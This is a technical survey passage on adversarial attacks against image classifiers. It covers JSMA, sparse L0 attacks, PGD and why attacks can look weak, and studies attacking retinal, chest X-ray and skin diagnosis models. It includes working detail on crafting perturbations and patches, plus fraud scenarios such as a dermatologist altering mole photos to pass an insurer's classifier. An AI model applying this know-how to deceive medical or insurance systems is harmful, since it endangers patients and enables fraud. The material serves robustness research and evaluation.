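Whether JSMA works can depend on whether it uses logits or probabilities. Defensive distillation trains a network on another network's softened probabilities, which makes the new network's probabilities so extreme that their gradients nearly vanish. On an MNIST network with this defence, Wiyatno and Xu found that the increasing attack succeeded on 0.1% of images with probabilities and 100% with logits. The defence had hidden the useful gradients without removing the network's errors, which is called gradient masking. Carlini and Wagner had reported that the logit and probability versions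 both failed against distillation, and the two papers do not resolve the disagreement. Either way, a low success rate for JSMA can come from the implementation rather than the model.

### Sparse attacks that outperform it

JSMA starts with no altered features and adds them greedily. Carlini and Wagner built an L0 attack that works in reverse. It first finds an adversarial example with every pixel free to change, then freezes the pixel that contributes least and searches again with the rest. It repeats this until it can no longer find an adversarial example. They tested the attack with no limit on the number of altered pixels, and the table gives the average number altered in successful attacks.

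| Attack | MNIST, easiest class | MNIST, random class | MNIST, hardest class | CIFAR-10, easiest class | CIFAR-10, random class | CIFAR-10, hardest class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA-Z | 20 | 56 | 180 | 20 | 58 | 150 |
| JSMA-F | 17 | 45 | 100 | 25 | 110 | 240 |
| Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack | 8.5 | 16 | 33 | 5.9 | 13 | 24 |

Almost every attack in the table succeeded on all images, so the attacks differ in how many pixels they changed. For a random target, JSMA changed about three to eight times as many pixels as Carlini and Wagner's attack. Their attack was 2 to 10 times slower than their own optimised version of JSMA, but it ran on ImageNet, where it succeeded on every image and changed 48 pixels on average when any wrong label counted as success.

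Newer attacks are also faster. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, replace the count of altered features, which has no useful gradient, with a smooth approximation:

δ₁²/(δ₁² + σ) + … + δₙ²/(δₙ² + σ)

With σ = 0.001, a feature that moves by 0.5 adds almost 1 to the count of changed features, and an unchanged feature adds nothing. Gradient descent can then reduce the loss and the count together. After each step, σ-zero resets the smallest changes to zero. On an undefended ImageNet network, it succeeded on all 1,000 test images, altering a median of 5 colour values and taking about 1.2 seconds per image.

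Cinà and colleagues did not test JSMA, so the comparison is indirect. Their attack, σ-zero, is untargeted, which makes the task easier. They also count an image that the network already misclassifies as needing no changes, which lowers the median. Even so, σ-zero handles large images that the standard JSMA cannot process.

Two other recent attacks fix the number of altered pixels in advance. Sparse-RS is a black-box attack that swaps pixels at random and keeps a swap only if it helps. *Sparse-PGD* (2024) adapts projected gradient descent to the L0 norm. It outperformed Sparse-RS on networks trained to resist L1 or L2 attacks but did worse on networks trained against L∞ or L0 attacks, where gradients are less informative. Cinà and colleagues tested all three attacks on one CIFAR-10 network trained to resist attack, allowing 24 colour values to change. σ-zero succeeded on 77% of images, Sparse-RS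 on 73% and Sparse-PGD on 66%.

The ranking of attacks can depend on how they are tested. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) counts whole pixels instead of single colour values and compares attacks with sparse-AutoAttack, an ensemble of two versions of Sparse-PGD and Sparse-RS. On standard CIFAR-10 benchmark models, σ-zero and an older L0 version of PGD failed on 1.8 to 5.8 times as many images as this ensemble. The paper's own attack, Gradient-guided Random Search, came within one percentage point of the ensemble or beat it in 17 of 18 settings, and was significantly stronger in 8. It needed less than half of the ensemble's maximum computation.

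JSMA relies on slopes to predict the effect of a full-range change, and the same paper measured how well they do so. It compared the predicted and actual changes in the true class's lead over its nearest rival when one more pixel changed. The correlation was only 0.10 to 0.28 on nine CIFAR-10 models trained to resist attack, −0.09 on the undefended CIFAR-10 model, and −0.21 to 0.04 on five ImageNet models. The measurements come from images that a search had already altered, so the slopes may be more reliable in JSMA's first rounds.

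Gradient-guided Random Search uses the slopes only to propose changes. It then runs the altered image through the model and checks the loss, keeping a change only if it helped. When the researchers removed this check, the attack failed on a further 9.1 to 29.2% of all images. JSMA has no such check and keeps every change.

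## Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the FGSM step several times with a smaller step size. It recomputes the gradient at each new point, so it can change direction when the loss curves, and it keeps the total change within the budget ε. The general method is a standard tool for constrained optimisation. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) describes PGD as the most popular white-box attack at the time.

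### The basic iterative method

In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues introduced the basic iterative method (BIM), an early version of PGD. BIM starts from the original image and changes every pixel by a small amount α in the direction FGSM would choose. It then clips each pixel to keep it within ε of its original value and within the valid range, and repeats the process using the gradient at the new image.

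"Adversarial examples in the physical world" sets the step size α to one grey level and the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives 10 steps at ε = 8 and 20 at ε = 16. This is enough for a pixel to change by the full ε, with a few steps to spare.

In their ImageNet test, BIM did more damage than FGSM at budgets below 48 grey levels but stopped improving at larger ones. BIM's finer changes did not always last when the researchers printed the altered images and photographed them with a phone. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that the FGSM images remained adversarial most often, and images from the iterative attack targeting the least likely class did so least often.

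### The algorithm

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, pointed out that repeated FGSM is essentially projected gradient descent on the negative of the loss. (The attacker climbs the loss, hence "descent" on its negative.) Each step of the L∞ version is

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xᵗ, y)))

where xᵗ is the altered input after t steps and Π is the projection, which replaces any point outside the permitted set with the nearest point inside it. For an L∞ budget, the projection is the same clipping that BIM uses. A feature that started at 0.5 with ε = 0.1 has to stay between 0.4 and 0.6, so 0.62 becomes 0.6.

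BIM starts from the original input, while the PGD of Mądry and colleagues starts from a random point within the budget. Some papers call both methods PGD. The potassium model, in which both high and low values indicate disease, shows why the starting point can matter. For a healthy patient in the middle of the range, at v = 0.5, the slope is zero. FGSM and BIM therefore leave the value unchanged, even though ε = 0.15 would let them reach 0.65 and cause a false diagnosis. At almost any random starting point the slope is nonzero, so PGD moves the value to one edge of the budget or the other.

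A random start can also make the attack fail. Suppose another healthy patient has v = 0.48 and ε = 0.11, so the attacker can reach any value from 0.37 to 0.59. The model reports disease only below 0.4 or above 0.6. A run that starts below 0.5 ends at 0.37 and succeeds, but a run that starts above 0.5 ends at 0.59 and fails. About 41% of random starts fail. To reduce this risk, the attacker can run the attack from several random points and count it as successful if any run succeeds. With five independent starts, the chance that all fail is about 1%.

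### A linear model and a curved one

PGD cannot beat FGSM on a linear model with the same L∞ budget. The signs of the gradient are the same everywhere, so each feature moves in the same direction at every step until that feature reaches its limit. PGD therefore ends at the same point that FGSM reaches in one step.

In the toy clinical model with ε = 0.1, five PGD steps of 0.02 from the original input lower the score from 0.5 to 0.35, 0.2, 0.05, −0.1 and finally −0.25, which is also the FGSM result. An attacker who stopped after three steps would do worse than FGSM, because the score would still be positive. Mądry and colleagues observed that when ε is small, the loss of a deep network is often linear enough for FGSM to find examples close to those of PGD.

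The two attacks differ once the slope changes within the budget. Suppose that a patient with the disease has the score

s = 0.045 − 0.5a − 0.1b + max(0, b − 0.03)

where a and b are changes to two lab values, each limited to ±0.1, and the model reports disease when s is above zero. The last term acts like a ReLU that switches on when b exceeds 0.03.

At the start, raising either value lowers the score. FGSM therefore raises both by 0.1, which gives s = 0.045 − 0.05 − 0.01 + 0.07 = 0.055. The model is now more confident in the correct diagnosis than before the attack. PGD, starting from zero with a step of 0.02, does better:

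| Step | a | b | Score s | Next move in b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.045 | up |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.033 | up |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.031 | down |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.013 | up |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.011 | down |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.02 | −0.007 | up |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.001 | down |

After the second step, b has passed 0.03 and the slope in b has changed sign, so PGD reverses direction in b while a keeps rising. The attack succeeds at the fifth step. At the sixth, the projection holds a at 0.10, but b crosses 0.03 again and the score is just above zero. An attacker who runs six steps must therefore keep the best point found rather than the last.

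### How much the extra steps add

Mądry and colleagues compared the two attacks on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8 grey levels, using PGD steps of two grey levels. The table gives the accuracy of three networks with the same design, two of them trained on adversarial examples.

| Training of the network | No attack | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
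| FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

An evaluator who ran only FGSM would have rated the second network the most robust of the three, although seven PGD steps fooled it on every image. The paper also criticises an earlier study that reported 70% accuracy under FGSM at ε = 0.7 on the 0-to-1 scale. At any ε above 0.5, an attacker can turn every image the same uniform grey, so no classifier could tell them apart. Accuracy stayed at 70% only because FGSM failed to find such a change.

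### Many peaks of similar height

On a deep network, gradient steps may stop at a local maximum, where no small move raises the loss, even though the loss may be higher elsewhere within the budget. To find out how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD repeatedly from random points around the same image, on both ordinary and adversarially trained networks.

In sets of 20 PGD runs, the loss rose in a similar way each time and soon levelled off. A second experiment ran PGD from 100,000 random starts for each of five example images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. For a given image and network, the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. These losses were much lower on the adversarially trained networks.

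The runs found more than one peak. Their end points were about as far apart as random points within the budget would be, and the changes were nearly at right angles to one another. Along a straight line between two peaks, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point. Some successful changes pointed against the gradient at the original image (their inner product with it was negative). FGSM cannot find such changes because it only moves features in the direction of the gradient's sign.

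If most local maxima of the loss are about equally high, an attacker gains little from searching for the highest one. Restarts can still matter when an image is close to the decision boundary, because a small difference in loss may determine whether the model misclassifies it.

### Is PGD the strongest first-order attack?

Mądry and colleagues called PGD a "universal" first-order adversary because of the loss experiment. A first-order attack uses the slopes of the loss but not its curvature. They conjectured that no such attack would find significantly higher maxima of the loss than PGD, so a network robust against PGD would be robust against all first-order attacks.

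This claim is empirical. It has not been proved that PGD finds the highest loss in a deep network, and the paper acknowledges that isolated, much higher peaks could exist. Its main evidence also comes from PGD, whose results could cluster tightly even if it consistently missed higher maxima. The paper's abstract offers a guarantee that "would protect against any adversary", but the conference version, *Towards deep learning models resistant to adversarial attacks* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2018), limits the guarantee to "a well-defined class of adversaries".

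Mądry and colleagues also ran PGD with a loss from Carlini and Wagner, which compares the logit of the true class with the highest logit among the other classes. This version lowered the accuracy of their robust networks slightly less than ordinary PGD did, to 94.0% instead of 93.2% on MNIST and 46.8% instead of 45.8% on CIFAR-10. These results support the conjecture, but they come from two datasets of small images and closely related attacks.

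Croce and Hein provided a harder test with Auto-PGD, another first-order attack. It starts with a step of 2ε and checks its progress at set intervals. If fewer than 75% of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step and returns to the best point found so far. It also uses momentum, which means that each move carries over part of the previous one. On robust networks, including those of Mądry and colleagues, Auto-PGD reached a higher loss than PGD with momentum at every step size tested.

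They then compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD on 43 defended models. With the usual cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 models. The PGD version that was most often the strongest of the six left the models with an average accuracy of 54.84%, compared with 54.00% for Auto-PGD. Switching to Carlini and Wagner's loss made a bigger difference, lowering these averages to 50.42% and 49.46%.

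PGD with a fixed step and cross-entropy loss is therefore not the strongest first-order attack, though better control of the step gained only about one percentage point on average. The evidence better supports a weaker reading of the conjecture, that a carefully run PGD is usually close to the best known gradient attack. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still measures robustness with AutoAttack, an ensemble that includes Auto-PGD.

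The claim also applies only to attackers who are allowed the same set of changes, so it doesn't show that L∞ PGD is stronger than JSMA, which may change a few features by any amount. It doesn't cover gradient-free black-box attacks either, which can do better than PGD when a defence hides useful gradients.

### Cost

PGD computes one gradient per step, so the total number of gradients is the number of steps times the number of starts. The results below are for an MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained on PGD examples. The perturbation budget was ε = 0.3, and they report a step size of 0.01 for the 40-step attack.

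| Attack | Gradients per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 1 start | 40 | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 1 start | 100 | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 starts | 800 | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts | 2,000 | 89.3% |

The last attack took fifty times as much computation as the first PGD attack and lowered accuracy by a further 3.9 points. An attacker can stop working on an image as soon as one run succeeds, so mainly robust models require the full computation.

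Comparisons between attacks should account for how much computation each one uses. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 102 attack implementations, gave every attack the same maximum number of forward and backward passes. Limiting only the number of steps would be unfair, since some attacks use several passes per step or restart internally.

### How PGD can look weak

PGD may have a low success rate because of its settings. The first thing to check is whether the step size times the number of steps is at least ε, since a feature starting from its original value can't otherwise reach its limit. From a random start, the distance to the limit can be as much as 2ε. In the curved example, ten steps of 0.001 lower the score only to 0.039.

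Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, found this problem in the published evaluation of a defence that combined several networks. The original attack had used 10 steps of 0.003 at ε = 0.031. The steps add up to only 0.030, so a pixel that started from its original value could not quite reach its limit even if it never changed direction. The defence kept 48% accuracy. With 100 steps, its accuracy fell to zero. (These and their other image results come from samples of 100 images.)

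More steps do not help if each one is too large. In the curved example, PGD with a step size of 0.2 jumps between b = 0.1 and b = −0.1 forever, and the score alternates between 0.055 and 0.005 without going below zero. Croce and Hein found that the loss levels off after a few steps unless the step size is extremely small, which does not give better results either. The number of steps alone is a poor measure of an attack's strength.

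Some attacks omit the sign function and add the raw gradient, which can be so small that the input hardly moves. Pintor and colleagues re-tested a defence that had kept 77% accuracy under an attack of this kind. When they restored the sign function and doubled the number of steps to 100, accuracy fell to 1%.

Even taking the sign of the gradient does not help if the gradient is exactly zero. Multiplying the toy model's weights and bias by 100 would leave every diagnosis unchanged but raise the patient's score from 0.5 to 50. The probability of disease would then be so close to 1 that 32-bit arithmetic would round it to 1 and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss to zero, so PGD would not move from the original input.

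Croce and Hein showed the same effect on a CIFAR-10 network, where PGD became much more effective after they divided the logits by a constant. They also proposed a loss that this scaling does not affect. It divides the difference between the true class's logit and the largest other logit by the difference between the largest and third-largest logits, so it requires at least three classes and cannot be used for a yes/no diagnosis. One alternative is to attack the logits directly, which Pintor and colleagues did to lower accuracy from 95% to 1% on an MNIST network with defensive distillation. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left accuracy at 99%.

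An attack can also fail because of its implementation. Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD code in the four most-used Python libraries for such attacks (Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks) returned the last point rather than the best one. In the curved example, this code would return the failed point from step six instead of the successful one from step five. On one defended network, the original attack had found and then discarded an adversarial example for 23% of the images.

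Even Auto-PGD's results depend on the implementation. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) summarises results from AttackBench, which scores each attack by how close it comes, over a range of budgets, to the best results of all the tested attacks combined. On CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD scored 90.9% in the AdvLib library and 26% in ART. The paper attributes such gaps to details such as the number of restarts and the loss. A paper that reports only "PGD at ε = 8/255" therefore omits much of what determines the result.

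### The L2 version

With an L2 budget, PGD follows the gradient itself and not just its signs. Each step has a fixed length α:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · g / ‖g‖₂)

where g is the gradient at xᵗ. If the total change δ becomes longer than ε, the projection multiplies every entry by ε / ‖δ‖₂, which shortens the change without altering its direction. Clipping to the valid range can only shorten it further.

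To change the toy patient's diagnosis, FGSM had to move each of the four lab values by about 0.067, a change with an L2 length of 0.133. The L2 attack needs a length of only 0.108. It changes the values by about (−0.094, 0.047, −0.024, −0.012). Most of the change is in the first value, which has the largest weight and moves further than any value does under FGSM.

Pintor and colleagues used this version on sound. Their network recognised four spoken words with 99% accuracy from spectrograms, which show the strength of each frequency over time. The attack took 200 steps of length 5 with a budget of 50, both in spectrogram units. After the researchers turned the altered spectrograms back into sound and tested them again, the network's accuracy was zero, although people could still recognise the words perfectly.

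L2 results need the same caution as L∞ results. Mądry and colleagues reported that their MNIST network, trained against L∞ changes of 0.3, stayed fairly accurate under L2 attacks of length 4.5, which are large enough to confuse people too. They also found that the network's first layer ignored pixels below certain brightness thresholds. Below such a threshold the gradient is zero, so PGD cannot detect that a larger change to the pixel would have an effect. Some of the apparent L2 robustness may therefore have come from gradient masking.

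## Eye, chest and skin classifiers attacked with full access

In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced that it had approved the first image-reading algorithm that can make a diagnosis without a clinician. Four days later, *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues, 2018) reported that PGD could make three medical classifiers give the wrong answer on every test image, and argued that health care offers unusually strong reasons to attempt such an attack.

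### Three classifiers and two attacks

The first classifier checked photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy (eye damage from diabetes) serious enough for referral. The second looked for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. The third distinguished melanoma from benign moles in close-up photographs of skin. All three used ResNet-50, a 50-layer network already trained to classify ImageNet photographs, which the researchers trained further on public medical images.

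The attacks used PGD with 20 steps and ε = 0.02, always targeting the wrong class. The paper does not give the pixel scale, so an ε of 0.02 could be about five grey levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1, or half that if they run from −1 to 1. The paper also gives no separate step size, and its formula uses ε for the step.

The researchers also made adversarial patches, which are small pictures that the attacker pastes over part of an image. To train a patch, an algorithm places it on many training images at random positions and angles and adjusts its pixels to raise the average log-probability of the wrong class. The same patch works on any patient's image, whereas PGD has to compute a new change for each one. A patch has no L∞ budget, and it completely replaces one area of the image, where anyone can see it. As a control, the researchers pasted in natural patches, made from the images that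 the model most confidently assigned to the target class.

Besides accuracy, they reported the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also called AUC), which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen diseased image a higher disease score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Input | Eye, accuracy | Eye, AUROC | Chest, accuracy | Chest, AUROC | Skin, accuracy | Skin, AUROC |
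|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% | 0.910 | 94.9% | 0.937 | 87.6% | 0.858 |
| PGD, white-box | 0.00% | 0.000 | 0.00% | 0.000 | 0.00% | 0.000 |
| PGD, transferred | 0.01% | 0.002 | 15.1% | 0.014 | 37.9% | 0.071 |
| Natural patch | 78.5% | 0.828 | 92.1% | 0.539 | 67.5% | 0.482 |
| Adversarial patch, white-box | 0.3% | 0.000 | 0.00% | 0.000 | 0.00% | 0.000 |
| Adversarial patch, transferred | 3.9% | 0.000 | 9.7% | 0.004 | 1.37% | 0.000 |

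Under white-box PGD, the models misclassified every image, with an average confidence of 100%. Their AUROC was zero, which is worse than guessing, because every healthy image scored higher than every diseased one. To get that result, the attacker has to know the right answer for every image and alter all of them, so that healthy images are classified as diseased and diseased ones as healthy. Someone committing fraud would usually want only one of these errors, and only for certain patients.

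Accuracy can be misleading, as with the natural patch on chest X-rays, which hardly reduced accuracy but lowered the AUROC to 0.539, little better than guessing. This can happen only if one class is much more common than the other, so that a model can be accurate by giving the common answer almost every time.

For the transferred attacks, the researchers computed the changes on another ResNet-50 that they had trained independently. This is a grey-box attack because the attacker knows the architecture, though the researchers call it black-box. PGD transferred almost perfectly on retinal photographs and much less well on skin images, where it made the model misclassify about 57% of those it had first classified correctly. The patches transferred better than PGD on X-rays and skin images but slightly worse on retinal photographs.

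### The case for a motive

The United States spent about $3.3 trillion on health care in 2016, and medical fraud cost as much as $272 billion in 2011, according to an estimate cited in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019), a policy article in *Science*. Some doctors and hospitals already "upcode", billing for a more expensive service than the one they provided. The article treats such practices as a sign that the incentives for more sophisticated attacks may already exist. It also describes a less clear-cut case. The website of the Endocrine Society, a medical association, advised doctors not to bill for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because insurers were likely to reject that combination, and to bill for the component diseases instead. Every code on such a claim is true, but the doctor has chosen the codes to get past a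 filter.

The 2018 paper describes a hypothetical insurer that pays for removing a mole only if a classifier confirms that surgery is necessary. A dermatologist paid per procedure could add noise to pictures of harmless moles so that the classifier approves their removal. If the dermatologist altered only borderline cases, a human reviewer could hardly prove wrongdoing, because specialists often disagree about such cases. The paper also mentions a real dermatologist in Florida who was sentenced to 22 years in prison after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures.

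Drug companies could have a similar reason to cheat. If regulators let an algorithm measure tumours before and after treatment, a company could alter the later scans to make its drug look effective. Insurers could attack in the opposite direction from doctors. If the rules required an insurer to pay for eye surgery whenever a model confirmed diabetic retinopathy, the insurer could add noise to mildly positive images so that fewer patients qualified.

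Finlayson and colleagues argue that software could detect a seemingly easier attack, submitting another patient's picture, because retinal images, X-rays and skin photographs are often as distinctive as fingerprints. Adversarial noise leaves the patient's identity intact. *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2020) also describes small, bounded noise as a more likely attack than other manipulations, because the result is certain to look realistic.

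Slee (2019), in *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning*, objects that the *Science* article looks at the problem from the insurer's side. A doctor may change an input to correct a model's mistake, which Slee calls a workaround. When nobody knows the true diagnosis, a workaround and an attack can look the same. Both are adversarial examples under the "prediction change" definition given earlier, but a workaround is not one under "corrupted instance". Slee also complains that the article neglects attacks by insurers. That is a fair criticism of the *Science* article, but the 2018 paper included such an attack in its retinopathy example.

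The disagreement matters for defences. The *Science* article proposes that devices store a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of each image at capture, so that investigators can later check whether anyone has altered the file. Slee argues that this would also turn doctors into supervised data-entry technicians, unable to correct bad automated decisions. He would rather start from the conflicting interests of everyone involved, including insurers.

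### Who has the image, and who has the gradients?

Besides a motive, a white-box PGD attacker needs the model's parameters and access to the digital image before it reaches the model. In the skin example, the dermatologist takes the photograph and can alter it, but the insurer or a contractor runs the model and holds its parameters. A drug company would also have access to the images but not the parameters, unless the regulator published the model.

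An insurer that ran its own classifier would have both the images and the gradients, but it would have little reason to attack the model because it could change the score or the payment threshold directly. It would have reason to alter images only if someone else ran the model, and then it would probably not have the gradients.

The people most likely to have a model's parameters are its developers, and perhaps the technical staff of a hospital that runs the software on its own computers. They could carry out a white-box attack if they could also alter images before the model receives them. But anyone with that much access might find it easier to change the model's output or the patient's record.

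Finlayson and colleagues note that most medical classifiers start from a handful of well-known pretrained networks, and they expect developers to publish their architectures for transparency. This would help an attacker build a surrogate but would not reveal the weights, so the relevant result for the dermatologist is the transferred PGD attack on skin images. It was the weakest of the PGD attacks, leaving accuracy at 37.9%, compared with 0% under white-box PGD.

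A dishonest doctor may not need gradients. The *Science* article notes that rotating an image to a particular angle can fool modern networks, and a dermatologist can hold the camera at any angle. Someone who could see the model's answers might keep taking photographs until one gave the answer they wanted. In the 2018 paper's other example, an ophthalmologist sticks an adversarial patch to the camera lens. A hash would not reveal either trick, because the image is already misleading when the device captures it.

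The harm an attack could do also depends on whether a person checks the image. Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, point out that changes too small to see have very limited effect on a diagnosis when medical experts are involved. The danger is greatest for systems that decide without a doctor, and for borderline images that a doctor's opinion would not settle.

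In March 2019, Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet found a cutting-edge adversarial attack in health care. The Berkman Klein Center (2019), the Harvard research centre where two of them worked, said that adversarial examples had not made a significant impact outside research. *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence*, a review from the same year, called the risk "somewhat theoretical at present". These statements cover only the period up to 2019, and they are weak evidence that no attacks took place, since an attacker committing fraud would try to keep the image looking normal and the diagnosis plausible.

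### Attacks smaller than one grey level

Finlayson and colleagues did not run FGSM, and they tested PGD at only one perturbation budget, which was too large to show differences between attacks. Ma and colleagues used the same three tasks and the same type of network to compare FGSM with three iterative attacks at much smaller budgets. All four attacks were white-box and untargeted.

BIM took 40 steps of ε/40, and PGD took 20 steps of ε/10 from a random start. The fourth attack, which Ma and colleagues call CW, was a version of PGD that used Carlini and Wagner's loss, also with 20 steps of ε/10. Ma and colleagues trained two more chest X-ray models, one with a third class (mass) and one with a fourth (nodule). The table gives accuracy under each attack.

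| Attack | Eye, ε = 1/255 | Skin, ε = 1/255 | Chest, ε = 1/255 | Chest, ε = 0.3/255 | Chest, 3 classes, ε = 0.3/255 | Chest, 4 classes, ε = 0.3/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.03% | 87.62% | 93.99% | 93.99% | 90.01% | 84.26% |
| FGSM | 1.15% | 29.98% | 1.90% | 16.26% | 10.07% | 3.01% |
| BIM | 0.00% | 0.21% | 0.00% | 1.60% | 0.72% | 0.19% |
| PGD | 0.00% | 0.43% | 0.00% | 0.56% | 0.30% | 0.08% |
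| CW | 0.04% | 0.21% | 0.00% | 0.49% | 1.84% | 0.17% |

At ε = 1/255, the iterative attacks succeeded on almost every image, so they differed on only a few. At 0.3/255, BIM did slightly worse than PGD on all three chest models despite taking twice as many steps. BIM's steps add up to exactly ε, so a pixel that changes direction even once can't reach its limit, while PGD's steps add up to 2ε.

The attacked accuracies for skin appear to count only the 467 of 533 test images that the model classified correctly before the attack. The reported 29.98% matches 140 out of 467, and 0.21% matches one out of 467. By the definition used earlier, accuracy under FGSM would be 140 out of 533, or 26.3%.

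On chest X-rays, Ma and colleagues found that models with more classes were easier to attack. These models also had lower clean accuracy, which could exaggerate the effect, but the order stays the same after correcting for this. If the figures count all images, FGSM's success rate at ε = 0.3/255 rises from about 83% with two classes to 89% with three and 96% with four. If they count only the images the model originally classified correctly, the rates are about one point higher.

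The two-class chest model was a weak diagnostic tool even before the attack. Its accuracy was 94%, but its AUC was only 0.61, compared with 0.94 for the pneumothorax model of Finlayson and colleagues. The two-class model's collapse under attack is therefore less informative than the retinal model's, which had an AUC of 0.82 beforehand.

These budgets are also too small for many real image files. Ma and colleagues scaled pixel values to run from −1 to 1. If ε refers to that scale, 1/255 is half a grey level and 0.3/255 is less than a sixth of one. Even on the 0-to-1 scale, 0.3/255 is less than a third of a level, so rounding to 256 grey levels would erase it. (Hospital X-ray files often have many more levels, and there such a change could survive.)

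### Are medical images easier to attack than photographs?

Ma and colleagues concluded that attacks need much smaller changes to medical images than to natural ones. Their attacks generally succeeded with changes below 1/255, whereas they say that attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet often need more than 8/255.

The comparison is uneven because the figure for natural images, which comes from earlier experiments by Kurakin and colleagues, is for targeted attacks, and these are harder with ImageNet's 1,000 classes than with two. An untargeted attack on an ImageNet model under the same settings would have been a fairer test. Kurakin and colleagues found that untargeted FGSM halves accuracy on ImageNet with a perturbation of two grey levels.

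Ma and colleagues found more direct evidence by plotting the loss around individual medical and natural images. They moved each image in two adversarial directions at once, by up to 8/255 in each direction. The loss rose very steeply around the medical images and stayed fairly flat around the natural ones. This fits their conclusion, but they plotted only a handful of images.

Ma and colleagues propose two reasons for the difference. The first is that medical images contain rich biological textures, and the networks were sensitive to larger areas of some of these images, including areas irrelevant to the diagnosis. They call this only a partial explanation, since natural images can have complex textures too. They consider the second reason, the size of the networks, more important. They argue that ResNet-50, which was built to separate 1,000 kinds of object, has far more capacity than a yes/no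 diagnosis requires, and that this excess capacity makes the loss steep. The number of pixels can't explain the difference, because medical and ImageNet images enter the network at the same size.

*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness and Clinical Safety of Quantized Hierarchical Transformers*, a 2026 paper on malaria microscopy, cites other possible reasons: medical images are highly standardised, their foregrounds and backgrounds overlap, and labelled examples are scarce.

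### Easy to make and easy to detect

Ma and colleagues also found that the altered images were easy to detect. They trained detectors on the numbers the image classifier computes in its inner layers. One detector measured how close an image's numbers were to those of training images from the same class (kernel density). Another applied a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, to the numbers from the image classifier's second-to-last layer.

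The kernel density and random forest detectors worked almost perfectly, with AUCs of at least 0.99 and 0.98 respectively against every attack on every dataset. Two other detectors were less reliable. One, based on the distances between an image and its nearest neighbours at each layer, had an AUC of only 0.65 against FGSM on skin images.

For every detector and dataset, FGSM was the hardest attack to detect or tied for hardest. On skin images, the nearest-neighbour detector had an AUC of 0.93 against PGD and 0.96 against CW. The iterative attacks did more damage but also left clearer traces in the network, so an attacker trying to evade such a detector might do better with fewer steps.

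Ma and colleagues explain the traces by shifts in the network's attention. In their examples, an attack on a photograph moved attention to another part of the same object, such as from a cat's ear to its face, while an attack on a medical image moved it from the lesion to areas irrelevant to the diagnosis. The network's internal representations of medical images were also simpler, so a small distortion stood out more.

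Detectors trained only on FGSM or PGD images reached an AUC of 1.00 against all the other attacks. This is probably too optimistic, because the training and test sets used the same underlying images. The detectors had already been trained on each patient's picture, both unaltered and altered by a different attack. On skin images, they scored higher against attacks they had not trained on than the random forest scored against FGSM (0.99) in the main test, which used new images.

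A more serious limitation is that none of the attacks tried to avoid detection. An attacker with white-box access could include the detector in the loss and search for a change that fools both the detector and the classifier. *Digital Watermarking as an Adversarial Attack on Medical Image Analysis* (Apostolidis and Papakostas, 2022) describes a later method of this kind, which can be added to any attack to hide its traces in the network.

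### Does a smaller network help?

Ma and colleagues blamed oversized networks but tested only ResNet-50. In *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness*, Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues (2022) compared four ResNets, with 8, 20, 32 and 50 layers, and CBR-LargeT, a plain network with five convolution layers. They trained each network from scratch ten times on different splits of the data.

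The chest X-ray models detected pneumonia and the skin models detected melanoma. A third set of models classified optical coherence tomography (OCT) images, which are cross-sections of the retina, as normal or as one of three diseases. FGSM and PGD targeted the class to which the model gave the lowest probability, and PGD took 20 steps of ε/10.

Rodriguez and colleagues give ε values between 0.01 and 10 without stating a unit. Their pixel values ran from 0 to 1, and they give training budgets such as 3/255, so ε must be in units of 1/255. On this reading, ε = 1 is one grey level. The models in the table below had no defences, and their accuracy on clean images was between 95% and 97.5%.

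| Network | Chest, ε = 1, FGSM | Chest, ε = 1, PGD | Skin, ε = 0.1, FGSM | Skin, ε = 0.1, PGD | OCT, ε = 2, FGSM | OCT, ε = 2, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBR-LargeT | 88.8% | 88.4% | 92.8% | 92.6% | 88.6% | 78.4% |
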